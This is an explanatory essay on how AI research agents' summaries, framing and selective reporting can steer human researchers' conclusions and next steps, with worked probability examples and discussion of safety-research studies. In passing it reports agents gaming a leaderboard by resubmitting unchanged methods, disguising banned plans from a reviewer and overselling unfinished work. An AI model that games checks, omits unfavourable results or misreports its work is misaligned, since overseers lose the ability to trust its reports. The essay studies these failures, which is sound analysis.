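# How AI-written summaries and framing can steer researchers' judgment without intent to deceive

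## How an AI-written report comes between data and researcher

Research agents are AI systems that carry out research steps, such as coding, running experiments and writing up results, with little supervision. In most cases people still decide what the results mean and what to study next, usually from a report the agent wrote. In writing it, the agent has to leave out most of its work, stress some findings over others and choose how confidently to word them. These choices can change a researcher's conclusions even when the agent has no intent to deceive. The problem has drawn particular attention in AI safety because a leading plan in that field is to have AI agents do much of the research on whether other AI systems are safe to release.

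In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher wants to make a language model more honest by training it with a penalty for stating falsehoods. She asks a research agent to try the method. The agent builds 20 variants with different penalties and mixes of training examples, trains a copy of the model with each, and scores every copy on a test of honest answering. The original model scores 71 percent. Three variants score higher, twelve score about the same and five score lower. The agent then writes a one-page report on the best variant, with its score of 76 percent and a chart, under the heading "Penalty training substantially improves honesty". Near the bottom, the agent adds a line saying that other configurations were less effective. The researcher reads the page and spends the next two weeks of her computing budget on the method.

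Every number on that page is correct, but the agent chose which results to include and devoted the page to one of twenty variants. Five of the others made the model less honest, and with twenty attempts, one may come out ahead by chance alone. If the researcher had seen all the scores side by side, she might have first asked for a rerun of the best variant.

The agent also chose how to interpret the result. Suppose the winning copy answers "I don't know" more often, and the test counts that as honest. The agent interpreted the higher score as greater honesty, but the copy could just as well be declining questions in general, including ones it could answer. Adding the missing nineteen scores would not fix this, because the problem is in how the agent got from a score to a claim.

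The report's wording also affects what the researcher does next. The agent wrote the heading "Substantially improves honesty," but it could have described the same result as "scored five points higher on one test, in one run." Two weeks of computing looks like a sensible response to the heading, while the plainer description would call for an afternoon of further checks.

### Steering without an aim to mislead

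Unintended steering occurs when the way an AI reports evidence changes what a researcher concludes or pursues, without any aim to mislead. The two weeks of computing are an example if a fuller or plainer report would have led the researcher to do something else. Any one-page report leaves out nearly everything, and omission alone doesn't prove that anyone's conclusion changed. Showing steering requires comparing what people conclude from the report with what they conclude from the evidence itself, or from a different report of it.

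Fabrication means inventing results, such as a score for a run that never took place. The agent in the example invented nothing, but its report left out nineteen variants. The difference matters to anyone who checks the agent's work against the run log, which is the full record of its commands, the outputs it saw and its messages. They can catch an invented score by looking at the right line of the log, but checking the one reported variant won't reveal the other nineteen.

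The researcher stated no opinion in her request, and the agent may have led with the best variant simply because most of the research papers it learned from lead with what worked. Sycophancy, which means echoing a view the user has stated, can produce a very similar report. If she had written that she was fairly sure the penalty worked, and the agent had leaned towards good news for that reason, it would have presented her own opinion back to her as a finding.

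The AI in this example has no hidden aim, so it is not committing deliberate sabotage. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, count an agent as scheming if it "covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective". They set aside sabotage by such agents as a separate kind of failure and argue that research by agents with no such objective could still mislead people about safety. If they are right, a laboratory could screen its agents for hidden objectives, find none, and still lose the two weeks of computing.

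Researchers in several fields already have terms for what goes wrong in reports. Selective reporting means presenting some results and leaving out others, so that the reported part misrepresents the whole. Framing is wording, order and emphasis that change a reader's judgment while the stated facts stay the same. For example, "three of the twenty variants helped" and "seventeen of the twenty variants did not help" describe the same finding, but a reader may well judge them differently. Spin is wording that makes a finding look stronger or more favourable than the data warrant, whether or not the writer intended it. Writing that a change "substantially" improved results is spin when the data come from a single run on a single test. Overclaiming means reporting that more was done or shown than the agent's run log supports, as when an agent writes that it confirmed a gain on several tests after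 running one.

Whether a report steers a researcher's judgment also depends on her habits as a reader. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. The researcher in the example could have opened the run log at any time but did not. If the penalty does not in fact improve honesty, she overrelied on the agent.

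Her case also suggests two possible safeguards. One is access to the raw data, so that the reader has the underlying results, source texts or run logs as well as the AI's account of them. The other is an adversarial second opinion, in which a person or another AI reviews the first account to find what is wrong with it. Neither is obviously sufficient, and the researcher in this case already had the raw data.

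### Who sets the direction

The example assumes that people set the direction while AI supplies the ideas and carries them out. The researcher decides that honesty is worth working on and which line of work gets the computing budget. The agent thinks up the variants, writes the code, runs the training and drafts the account. The AI company Anthropic found a similar pattern outside research when it analysed about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the planning decisions, and the company's model Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

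Direction and execution are not fully separate. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, jobs that look mechanical contain many judgement calls. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to read what the model did and how to present the results. Anyone who uses those results to set the next direction also relies on the agent's judgement calls, usually without knowing what they were.

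Some of these judgments are also hard to check afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise when it has no clear criteria for success and human judgment on it is systematically flawed. It is easy to check whether training code runs, but hard to tell whether a higher score on an honesty test means a more honest model. In the example, the agent wrote a heading that treated the second question as settled.

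Companies that build AI have begun to publish figures on how they divide work between people and AI agents. These figures are self-reported, and the companies have reasons to look both fast and firmly in charge. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still choose its research goals, which ideas and results to pursue, and whether to scale up, halt or release a system. Yet by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' working time.

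OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scheme covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running and analysing experiments, and communicating findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the output, which fits the company's account of who is in charge. But output grew in every category between January and August, including analysis and communication. So agents there increasingly analyse and report results before a person judges them.

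However, in OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who steps in partway has usually seen more than the final report, so the one-page report in the example may be a worse case than the typical one at OpenAI today.

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measurements of Claude's role in its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company put the share of this work that Claude "leads" at 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. On the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic used, AI "leads" when it can do most of the task itself after a person gives a broad instruction and supervises. AI either collaborated with people or led in more than 90 percent of the work. Claude did not work with full autonomy, which would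 include finding the problem as well as solving it, in any area the company measured. Anthropic derived these measurements from internal records such as Slack messages.

The press coverage of these figures is a small example of framing by human writers. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, keeps the company's word in quotation marks and gives its definition. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, changes the verb to "drives" and says Claude "also" collaborates on about 90 percent of the work, as if that were in addition to the 26 percent it leads. Presumably nobody meant to mislead, but a reader of the Bloomberg story could still think Claude's role is larger than the measurements support.

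In November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the speed-up came from their use of AI as a research assistant. It also found some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The investigation was only partly independent. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

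It seems fair to accept that people direct research at both companies, but AI-written reports can still steer their decisions. When a person freely chooses between two projects based on an AI-written page about each, the way those pages are written can still determine which project they choose.

### More output than people can read

Researchers who have the full record still rely on a one-page report, mostly because there is too much of the record to read. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name that was given 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. For 86 of them, the system produced a method that beat the published one, a paper and working code. That is a lot of papers for people to read closely, and the ratings reported for the whole set come from two AI reviewers.

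The way the system arrives at a paper resembles the 20-variant case, with more steps. ScientistTwo lists weaknesses in the best existing method, generates ideas for fixing them and tries the most novel ones on a small part of the benchmark. It drops the failures, runs the survivors in full, develops further ideas from the records of both, and finally selects a single best idea. The component that drafts the paper then works from that idea, its benchmark results and its ablation studies, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes. Nam and colleagues do not list the discarded ideas among the drafter's inputs. No part of the system needs an aim to hide them for the paper to come out without them. (Human authors also tend to write up what worked, so this is hardly a vice peculiar to machines.)

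Nam and colleagues audited 49 of the papers for accuracy and could reproduce every claimed score. They also checked for rule-breaking code, invented references and mismatches between the described method and the code. None of these checks would catch a result that a paper leaves out.

After drafting a paper, the system revises it to satisfy an AI reviewer, which scores it from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, the system runs extra experiments, revises the paper's claims and submits it again, until the paper reaches 8 or the allotted rounds run out. Nam and colleagues tested this loop on 49 papers, and the average score rose from 5.2 without revision to 7.6 after two rounds. When a different AI reviewer that had played no part in the system's development scored the papers, the average rose only from 5.6 to 5.7, although the share it would have accepted rose from 49 to 69 percent. Some of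 the improvement was evidently real, or at least visible to another reviewer, but a good deal of it looks like adaptation to the first reviewer.

Human readers may be open to something similar, since AI-written papers tend to be clearer than they are sound. In *ScientistOne* (Meng et al., 2026), an AI reviewer rated 15 papers from each of several research systems on four-point scales. Clarity was the highest-rated quality for every system, at 2.5 to 3.1, and soundness the lowest, at 1.1 to 2.3. The exact scores deserve limited weight because the reviewer was an AI. But a hurried researcher who takes clear prose as a sign of careful work would overrate papers like these. She can't safely leave the judgment to an AI reviewer either. *FARS* (2026) used one to score 165 papers from another paper-writing system and warned that its human evaluation had been stricter.

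Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe the problem of volume as users of AI agents. They gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and an instruction to make progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, which the researchers estimate would take them months to review fully. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, which is encouraging but weak evidence about the rest. They observe that publishing has always relied on an author having checked the work before anyone else saw it, and that with agents "the first look is already missing".

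They also cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output, so a majority spend a quarter or less. Whether that is too little depends on how often the output is wrong, which this figure does not measure.

AI companies produce even more output per reader. The Decoder reported that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to figures in Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One Anthropic system that monitors agents for dangerous conduct, not weak science, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

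## How reports without lies can mislead: the theoretical case

The agent in the honesty example tried 20 variants of penalty training and reported the best one. A simple probability calculation shows how much that choice can matter to a reader, even though every number in the report is correct.

### One result out of twenty

Suppose that before the experiment, the researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that penalty training works. If it works, each variant has an 80 percent chance of showing a statistically significant gain (the power of the test). If it doesn't, each variant still has a 5 percent chance of showing one by luck (the false-positive rate). All three figures are invented but typical of experimental research.

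Suppose a researcher reads about one significant gain and assumes that the agent ran one test. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 methods as promising as this one work. Tests show a significant gain for 16 of those 20 and for 4 of the 80 that don't work. Of the 20 methods that show a gain, 16 work, so her confidence that this one works should rise from 20 to 80 percent.

Now suppose she knows that the gain is the best of 20 independent tests. If the method works, at least one test is practically certain to show a gain. If it doesn't, each test has a 95 percent chance of showing no gain, so the chance that all 20 tests show none is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one shows a gain by luck is therefore about 64 percent. Of the same 100 methods, the agent would now report a gain for all 20 that work and about 51 of the 80 that don't. Her confidence that the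 method works should be 20 out of 71, or about 28 percent.

The agent's sentence about the winning variant is equally true in both cases. What it is worth depends on a number that the sentence leaves out:

| Independent tests run | Chance of at least one gain if the method works | Chance of at least one gain if it doesn't | Confidence that the method works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 80% |
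| 2 | 96% | 10% | 71% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 23% | 52% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 38% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% | 28% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 20% |

A gain reported after 100 tests gives the reader no evidence that the method works, because the agent would have found one either way.

Often she won't know how many tests the agent ran. If she initially thinks one test and 20 tests are equally likely, she should end up at about 39 percent, much closer to the lower figure than to the higher one. An agent that ran 20 tests is far more likely to have a gain to report, so a reported gain suggests that it ran many.

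The 28 percent figure assumes that the tests are independent. In the example, all the variants start from the same model and face the same honesty test, so their results are probably correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the 20 tests would be equivalent to a single test, and the figure would remain 80 percent. A real case falls between 28 and 80 percent.

It also matters that all 20 variants are attempts to support the same claim. If the agent had tested 20 unrelated methods, each with its own 20 percent chance of working, and reported one that showed a significant gain, 80 percent would still be about right for that method, though luck would probably have inflated the size of its gain. In the example, the heading "Penalty training substantially improves honesty" misleads readers by presenting the luckiest of 20 attempts as a finding about the method as a whole.

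Rerunning the winning variant would fix most of this, because the rerun would be a single new test, not one selected from many. A second significant gain would raise the researcher's confidence from 28 percent to 86 percent, and a failure would lower it to 8 percent. Seeing the other 19 scores would help even more. On these assumptions, a method that works should show a gain in about 16 of 20 variants, and a useless one in about 1. The agent found higher scores in three. Even if all three gains were statistically significant, that looks much more like a useless method than a working one. A researcher who suspects that penalty training works only with certain settings could reasonably give the three a second look, but she would need to see the scores to consider this.

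### What a reader should make of silence

A researcher who doesn't know what the agent left out can still reason from the fact that it left something out. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) apply this reasoning to sellers who know more than their buyers. They show that rational buyers should treat silence as bad news, and that sellers who expect this will reveal nearly everything.

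Suppose an inspector has graded used cars from 1 to 5, with equal numbers of each grade. Sellers can show the certificate or withhold it, but they can't forge it. If every seller withheld it, buyers would pay for an average car, a grade 3. Owners of grade 4 and 5 cars would then do better to show their certificates. Buyers would work out that the remaining cars are grades 1 to 3 and pay for a grade 2, so the owners of grade 3 cars would show theirs. That leaves grades 1 and 2, worth 1.5 on average, so the owners of grade 2 cars would show theirs too. In the end, only the owners of grade 1 cars withhold their certificates, and buyers can infer the grade of any car whose certificate they aren't shown.

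By the same reasoning, someone who reads about one variant out of 20 should assume that the other 19 went badly. But this reasoning only works if buyers know that a certificate exists and sellers can show it at no cost. A one-page report doesn't fully meet either condition, because the researcher may not know how many variants there were and every extra score takes up room on the page. Some omissions are therefore innocent.

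Sellers in the theory withhold information on purpose, whereas the agent may omit results unintentionally. Either way, a missing result is some evidence of a bad one, as long as good results are more likely than bad ones to be reported.

In practice, readers seem to infer too little from what a report leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple laboratory game between senders, who held private information, and receivers, who had to act on what they were told or not told. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least until they got repeated feedback.

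This kind of game differs greatly from work in a research group, and its receivers faced human senders, but the point about feedback still applies well. A researcher who acts on an agent's report may eventually learn whether the method works, but she will seldom learn what the report left out, so she gets little practice at judging omissions. She may also be less suspicious than the receivers were, because an AI agent has no obvious product to sell.

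### Errors that survive approval

Selection can mislead a reader even when the underlying result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues make a wider argument about research that contains errors nobody catches. They are concerned about a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches whether the next is safe. The plan's main product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. They argue that even without sabotage, people could be confident in a wrong assessment.

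The argument begins with hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and whose results people systematically misjudge. The lack of clear criteria is not enough on its own, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to write down the rule.

Bowkis and colleagues think safety research is full of such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they want to know. They can't responsibly give a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as scores on honesty tests or signals inside the network, and then judge what these imply about behaviour they can't observe. The step from a score of 76 percent to "more honest" is a small example. As evidence that expert judgment can go wrong for a long time, Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a medium once thought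 to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up.

The next premise is that developers train AI agents partly on human approval, and that people approve some wrong answers on tasks that are hard to supervise. Training then discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, even if no agent intends this.

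An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose an untrained agent makes ten errors per report. Six are obvious, and reviewers catch 90 percent of them. Four are subtle, and reviewers catch 10 percent of them. If training removes each type of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the obvious errors fall from six to 0.6 per report, but the subtle ones fall only from four to 3.6. The total falls from 10 to 4.2.

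After training, the reports contain 58 percent fewer errors, but reviewers find 84 percent fewer, down from 5.8 per report to 0.9. Anyone who judges the agent by the errors they find will greatly overestimate its improvement. Reviewers caught more than half of the errors before training, and now they catch about a fifth. If they respond by checking less, as people tend to do when they rarely find mistakes in a colleague's work, more errors could get through than before.

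Bowkis and colleagues go further and suggest that AI-written safety research could contain more errors after human review than comparable human research. That doesn't follow from training on approval alone, since the trained agent's reports still contain fewer undetected errors than the untrained agent's (3.3 against 4.2). Their claim needs additional premises, and they offer several.

Agents make mistakes unlike human ones. In one example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. A reviewer who did look could at least see the file name, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could reveal its purpose through wording that looks unremarkable to a person. Reviewers learn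 where to look from years of seeing people make mistakes, and that experience may be a poor guide to the mistakes agents make. Many of these mistakes would be easy to fix once someone had spotted them.

Bowkis and colleagues also raise the possibility that future agents will base their conclusions on concepts or arguments that people can't follow. This is the most speculative part of the case, because it concerns systems well beyond human ability. A more immediate worry is that more reports mean more errors in total and less time to check each report.

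They support the argument partly with behaviour researchers have already observed, including agents that oversell unfinished work. They acknowledge that many of those errors are fairly easy to catch at present. The claim that errors could become harder to catch is a prediction. The numbers above make it plausible, but they depend on the assumption that reviewers consistently miss certain errors, and one would have to measure whether reviewers do.

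### Ten papers on one assumption

A set of papers with no errors can still support a wrong conclusion if readers combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If readers treat the papers as independent, together they make a strong case. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them fails.

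They give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and an unsafe model passes half the time. A pass is then twice as likely from a safe model, so each reported pass doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the odds start at 1 to 1 and the tests are independent, ten passes raise them to 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 99.9 percent that the model is safe.

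Now suppose that all ten tests rest on the same assumption about how a dangerous model would behave, and that there is a 50 percent chance the assumption is wrong. An unsafe model still has a 50 percent chance of passing each test, but it passes all ten if the assumption is wrong and fails all ten if it is right. Passing ten tests is then no stronger evidence of safety than passing one. The odds of safety double only once, to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67 percent.

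Every paper reads the same in both cases and reports its own result correctly, but the chance that the model is unsafe is about one in a thousand in the first case and one in three in the second.

Even an unlikely shared flaw can do damage. Suppose the reader is 90 percent sure that the ten tests are independent and gives a 10 percent chance to the second case. Her confidence in the model's safety should then be about 95 percent. Another hundred papers of the same kind would leave it at about 95 percent, because nearly all of her remaining doubt concerns a flaw that the new papers would share. So a large output of AI-written research can make a conclusion look increasingly secure long after new papers have stopped adding support for it.

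Human researchers share assumptions too, but according to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents have further similarities because they share training data, training methods and sometimes identical weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Ten papers by copies of one agent lack the variety of habits and biases that ten human groups would bring. The people who review these papers may share blind spots as well.

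Some of these links are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are harder to find and may not show up when papers are compared two at a time. For example, suppose two coins are tossed, and a third is set to heads if they match and tails if they don't. Each pair of coins looks unrelated, even though any two determine the third.

Asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most could reduce the problem, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

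### When the agent also drafts the next steps

That argument is mostly about conclusions that people accept, but it applies at least as well to what they decide to do next. In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research as another important hard-to-supervise task. Steering includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

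Suppose the agent's page on penalty training ends with three suggested next steps: try a stronger penalty, try a larger model, or add more training examples. All three are sensible, but they presuppose that the penalty works. The list doesn't include checking whether the winning copy simply declines more questions, or dropping the method and spending the money on a rival one. The researcher is free to pick any step on the list and may pick well, but the agent has already settled the more important question of whether to continue with the method.

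A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in that list, because suggestions are neither true nor false. The run log wouldn't help much either, since nobody ran the missing options. Researchers usually discover a wrong conclusion by building on it, because later results may conflict with it. That works poorly here, since a direction she never took produces no results.

The premises about training also apply to lists of suggested next steps. People who rate these lists can tell whether the items sound sensible and feasible, but they can't compare a list with a better one they haven't seen. So training on their approval would favour suggestions that a reviewer readily recognises as good. If many groups use copies of the same agent, they may also receive similar lists, and a whole field could drift towards the same few projects without anyone deciding that it should.

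In a later stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents would invent new lines of research and the metrics for judging them, while people would assess results and allocate resources, rather like a funding body. A funding body can reject any application, but it can choose only among those it receives. It can call for different proposals, and a researcher can ask her agent for a longer list, but they first have to suspect that something is missing. Flaws in the metrics are more serious still, because they spread to all later work that tries to improve the score.

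An agent's list may still be no worse than the one the researcher would have drawn up alone. Her own list has gaps too, and the agent may suggest something she would never have considered. The theory gives a reason to expect that the list influences her choice, but finding out whether that influence is harmful would require comparing choices made with and without such lists.

### Whether research corrects itself

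An obvious objection is that human researchers already do all of this. They publish their successes but not their failures, follow fashions, and build on shared assumptions that turn out to be false. Science has made progress anyway, because later work exposes earlier mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues accept most of this. Physicists did abandon the aether, and went on to quantum mechanics and general relativity. But they argue that self-correction depends on how easily a field can test its ideas. It has worked well in physics and less well in psychology, where firm tests are harder to find. In safety research, they say, the decisive test may be releasing the system. If an assessment is too optimistic, people may find out only when a dangerous AI is already in use.

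A forum post, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes the difficulty as a trade-off between direct feedback and safety. Researchers learn fastest when they can try something, see what happens and adjust. The most direct way to do this is to put an idea fully into effect and measure the outcome, but when the outcome could be a disaster, they have to settle for safer, less direct feedback. Developers working to make AI more capable rarely face this choice, because they can train a model, run a benchmark and try again the same week.

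The strength of this reply depends on the type of research. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith (2025) observes that a lot of safety research looks like normal science, which humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating. He is correspondingly optimistic about people's ability to evaluate such research when AI does it. But he thinks some forms of safety research might be especially hard to evaluate.

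The honesty example is a case of normal science. If penalty training doesn't work, the researcher will probably notice during her two weeks of experiments and will have lost only that time. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is much stronger for a final judgment that a system is safe to release, where there may be no second attempt.

Even in normal science, though, correction relies on people making different mistakes. A second group catches the first group's error because it has different habits and tools, and often a motive to prove the first group wrong. If both groups use the same agent to plan the experiment and write the report, the second may repeat the error. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because groups could use agents from different companies. Nobody has shown how much independence that would restore.

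### Letting benchmarks decide

If human judgment is the weak point, perhaps researchers can remove it by fixing the measure of success in advance. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), is the most developed attempt. Two of the three are at Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 powered the research agents. The team chose the setting partly in answer to Bowkis and colleagues, reasoning that automation is comparatively safe when benchmarks chosen beforehand determine whether a fix works.

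The agents had to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, proposed a method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions.

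The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved: (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score). A method that raises a model from 60 to 80 percent closes half of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. If a method closes 64 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 1 percent on another, the ordinary average is 32.5 percent but the geometric mean is 8 percent. A method that left any benchmark at or below its starting point scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

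Several of their rules address the problems of the 20-variant report. Each agent had to write up its method before seeing any result, and the system then froze the text so that nobody could change it afterwards. An AI monitor compared each write-up with the code and rejected any that left out something a reader would need to repeat the experiment. The leaderboard ranked every scored method, including the failures. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per behaviour hidden from the agents.

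For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then picked methods for further testing and found that the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods did better than the baseline for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The audit is especially useful evidence because, like a fresh rerun of the best variant, it hadn't been used to select anything.

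Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

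They also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. The best human idea for a given behaviour was the best of about four. If every idea were equally good and the scores differed only through random noise, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations of that noise, on average. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because the methods held up well on the hidden benchmarks. But a reader told only that agents outperformed experienced researchers could not adjust for the upward bias.

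The agents discovered the value of repeated draws for themselves. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one such rerun reached the top three of a leaderboard, and no flagged method became a reported result. (In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. That is an attempt to mislead, and so a different problem from unintended steering.)

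Pre-specified benchmarks evidently can take much of the judgment out of deciding whether a method improved a score, but they move that judgment to the choice of benchmarks. Somebody still has to decide whether the tests measure deception, cover the cases that matter and predict gains that will last in real use. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks as proxies, caution that the results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research, and point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one. The choice of benchmarks also affects the outcome, since the improvement didn't generalise when agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several.

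In the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets reached similar scores, which they take to suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But people had set the goals and benchmarks for all the runs, so the finding concerns who should choose the approach once the goal is fixed.

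Left to themselves, the agents also tended to choose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. For power-seeking, 95 percent used one family of techniques. This similarity may be partly a side effect of a useful forum where the agents read one another's results. Without the forum, the share of the gap they closed on sycophancy fell from about 23 to 17 percent, though each figure comes from a single run. On two behaviours, the agents did switch techniques when another one scored better.

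Still, a researcher who asked such an agent for a shortlist would probably get several versions of one idea. To counter this, Chen and colleagues did two further runs in which an AI judge rejected proposals that weren't novel enough. The winning methods were more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audit, one of them did much better than its conventional counterpart and the other did worse. So for at least one behaviour, the agents' usual habits had made them miss a better method, and the benchmark score barely showed this.

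### Readers who discount what they read

The remaining objection is that researchers are not naive. They know that reports favour good news, and they mark down what they read.

Some researchers surely discount the gains they read about, but the right discount depends on facts that the report leaves out. A researcher who treats every reported gain as the best of 20 will be right about the penalty-training page. She will also assign a 28 percent probability to a gain from a single planned test that deserves 80 percent, and perhaps abandon a good method. General suspicion makes her believe too little instead of too much, and it doesn't help her tell the two reports apart. The participants Jin and colleagues studied were too trusting, even in a simple game built around withholding information.

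Careful reading also helps less with the other problems. If training on approval has removed the mistakes that attentive reviewers catch, an attentive reviewer will find few of the mistakes that remain. In the case of the ten papers, she can examine each one closely, find all ten sound and still be far too confident, because the weakness is in an assumption that none of them tested. Being more skeptical of a list of three next steps also won't reveal the fourth step that was left out.

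She can judge the result much better when the report contains the right facts. If the agent had added one more line, "best of 20 variants; 3 scored higher than the original model, 12 about the same and 5 lower", she could have worked out for herself how much to discount the result.

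## What AI summaries change in the research they summarise

A phrase like "best of 20 variants" limits what a reader can conclude from a result. Such limits are easily lost when a text is shortened, and researchers have measured how often AI models omit them when summarising published studies. Published studies suit this test because anyone can compare the summary with its source. An agent's account of its own experiments has to be checked against its run log.

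### Findings that grow broader

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. The models wrote 4,300 of these from a set of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and the other 600 from full medical articles.

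Two experts coded the scope of the conclusions in each text. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it took a limited conclusion from the source and moved it from the past tense to the present, extended it from the people studied to a whole category of people, or turned it into a recommendation. For example, one source reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. It left out the doses, the 26-week period, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index.

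Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a general conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 AI summaries contained one, first after a plain request and then after a request not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

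Peters and Chin-Yee report overgeneralisation rates of 26 to 73 percent for LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. These rates exclude the 20 percent found in the abstracts themselves, so LLaMA's 93 percent becomes 73. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

The errors mostly made conclusions broader. After the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 abstracts that had limited conclusions and narrowed only 3 of the 20 that had general ones.

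Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse, nearly doubling the odds of a general conclusion across the models. Only Claude's summaries improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they haven't tested this.

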